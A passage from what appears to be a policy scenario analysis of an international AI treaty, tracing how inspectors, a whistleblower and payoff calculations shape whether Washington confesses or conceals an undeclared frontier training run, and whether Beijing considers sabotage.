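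On day 20 the secretariat finds that a data centre has done more computing than its owner declared. A faulty meter could explain this, so the automatic response is mild. The secretariat takes more frequent readings and asks for access within three days. Washington admits the inspectors to one hall but keeps them out of another, which it says contains military work. The partial refusal suspends some US access to the Chinese market.

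On day 30 an engineer uses the protected channel to report that the closed hall is training an undeclared model. Beijing has an intercepted message that points to the same hall, but it passes on only the location because it doesn't want to reveal how it got the message. The secretariat asks to see that hall and two others, so that the request doesn't reveal either source.

Washington now puts the chance of exposure before completion at 60%, which reduces the value of concealment to 10. A late confession is worth nearly 20 if nobody attacks. With a 10% risk of attack it is worth about 13, so Washington should still confess. With a 20% risk it is worth about 6, and Washington should keep hiding the project. The choice therefore depends on how much Washington trusts Beijing's promise not to attack. To make the promise more believable, Beijing offers to stop its own largest training runs on the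 same day and to send engineers to live at the American site.

If Washington accepts, it declares the run on day 37. Both countries stop their largest runs, and visiting engineers confirm the chips are idle. The two governments seal the unfinished model so that neither can restart it without the other's key, and they begin exchanging the agreed benefits in monthly instalments. Inspections continue because the laboratory is still less than eight weeks from finishing and nobody can prove it has not kept a copy.

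The same signals might instead arrive on day 75. Washington may then think there is only a 30% chance of exposure in the remaining 15 days, which makes concealment worth 55 and confession unattractive even without any risk of attack. It questions the inspectors' credentials and asks for another week. The trade penalties take effect, but they cannot do much damage in two weeks. Beijing has to decide whether to sabotage the data centre on incomplete evidence or let the run finish.
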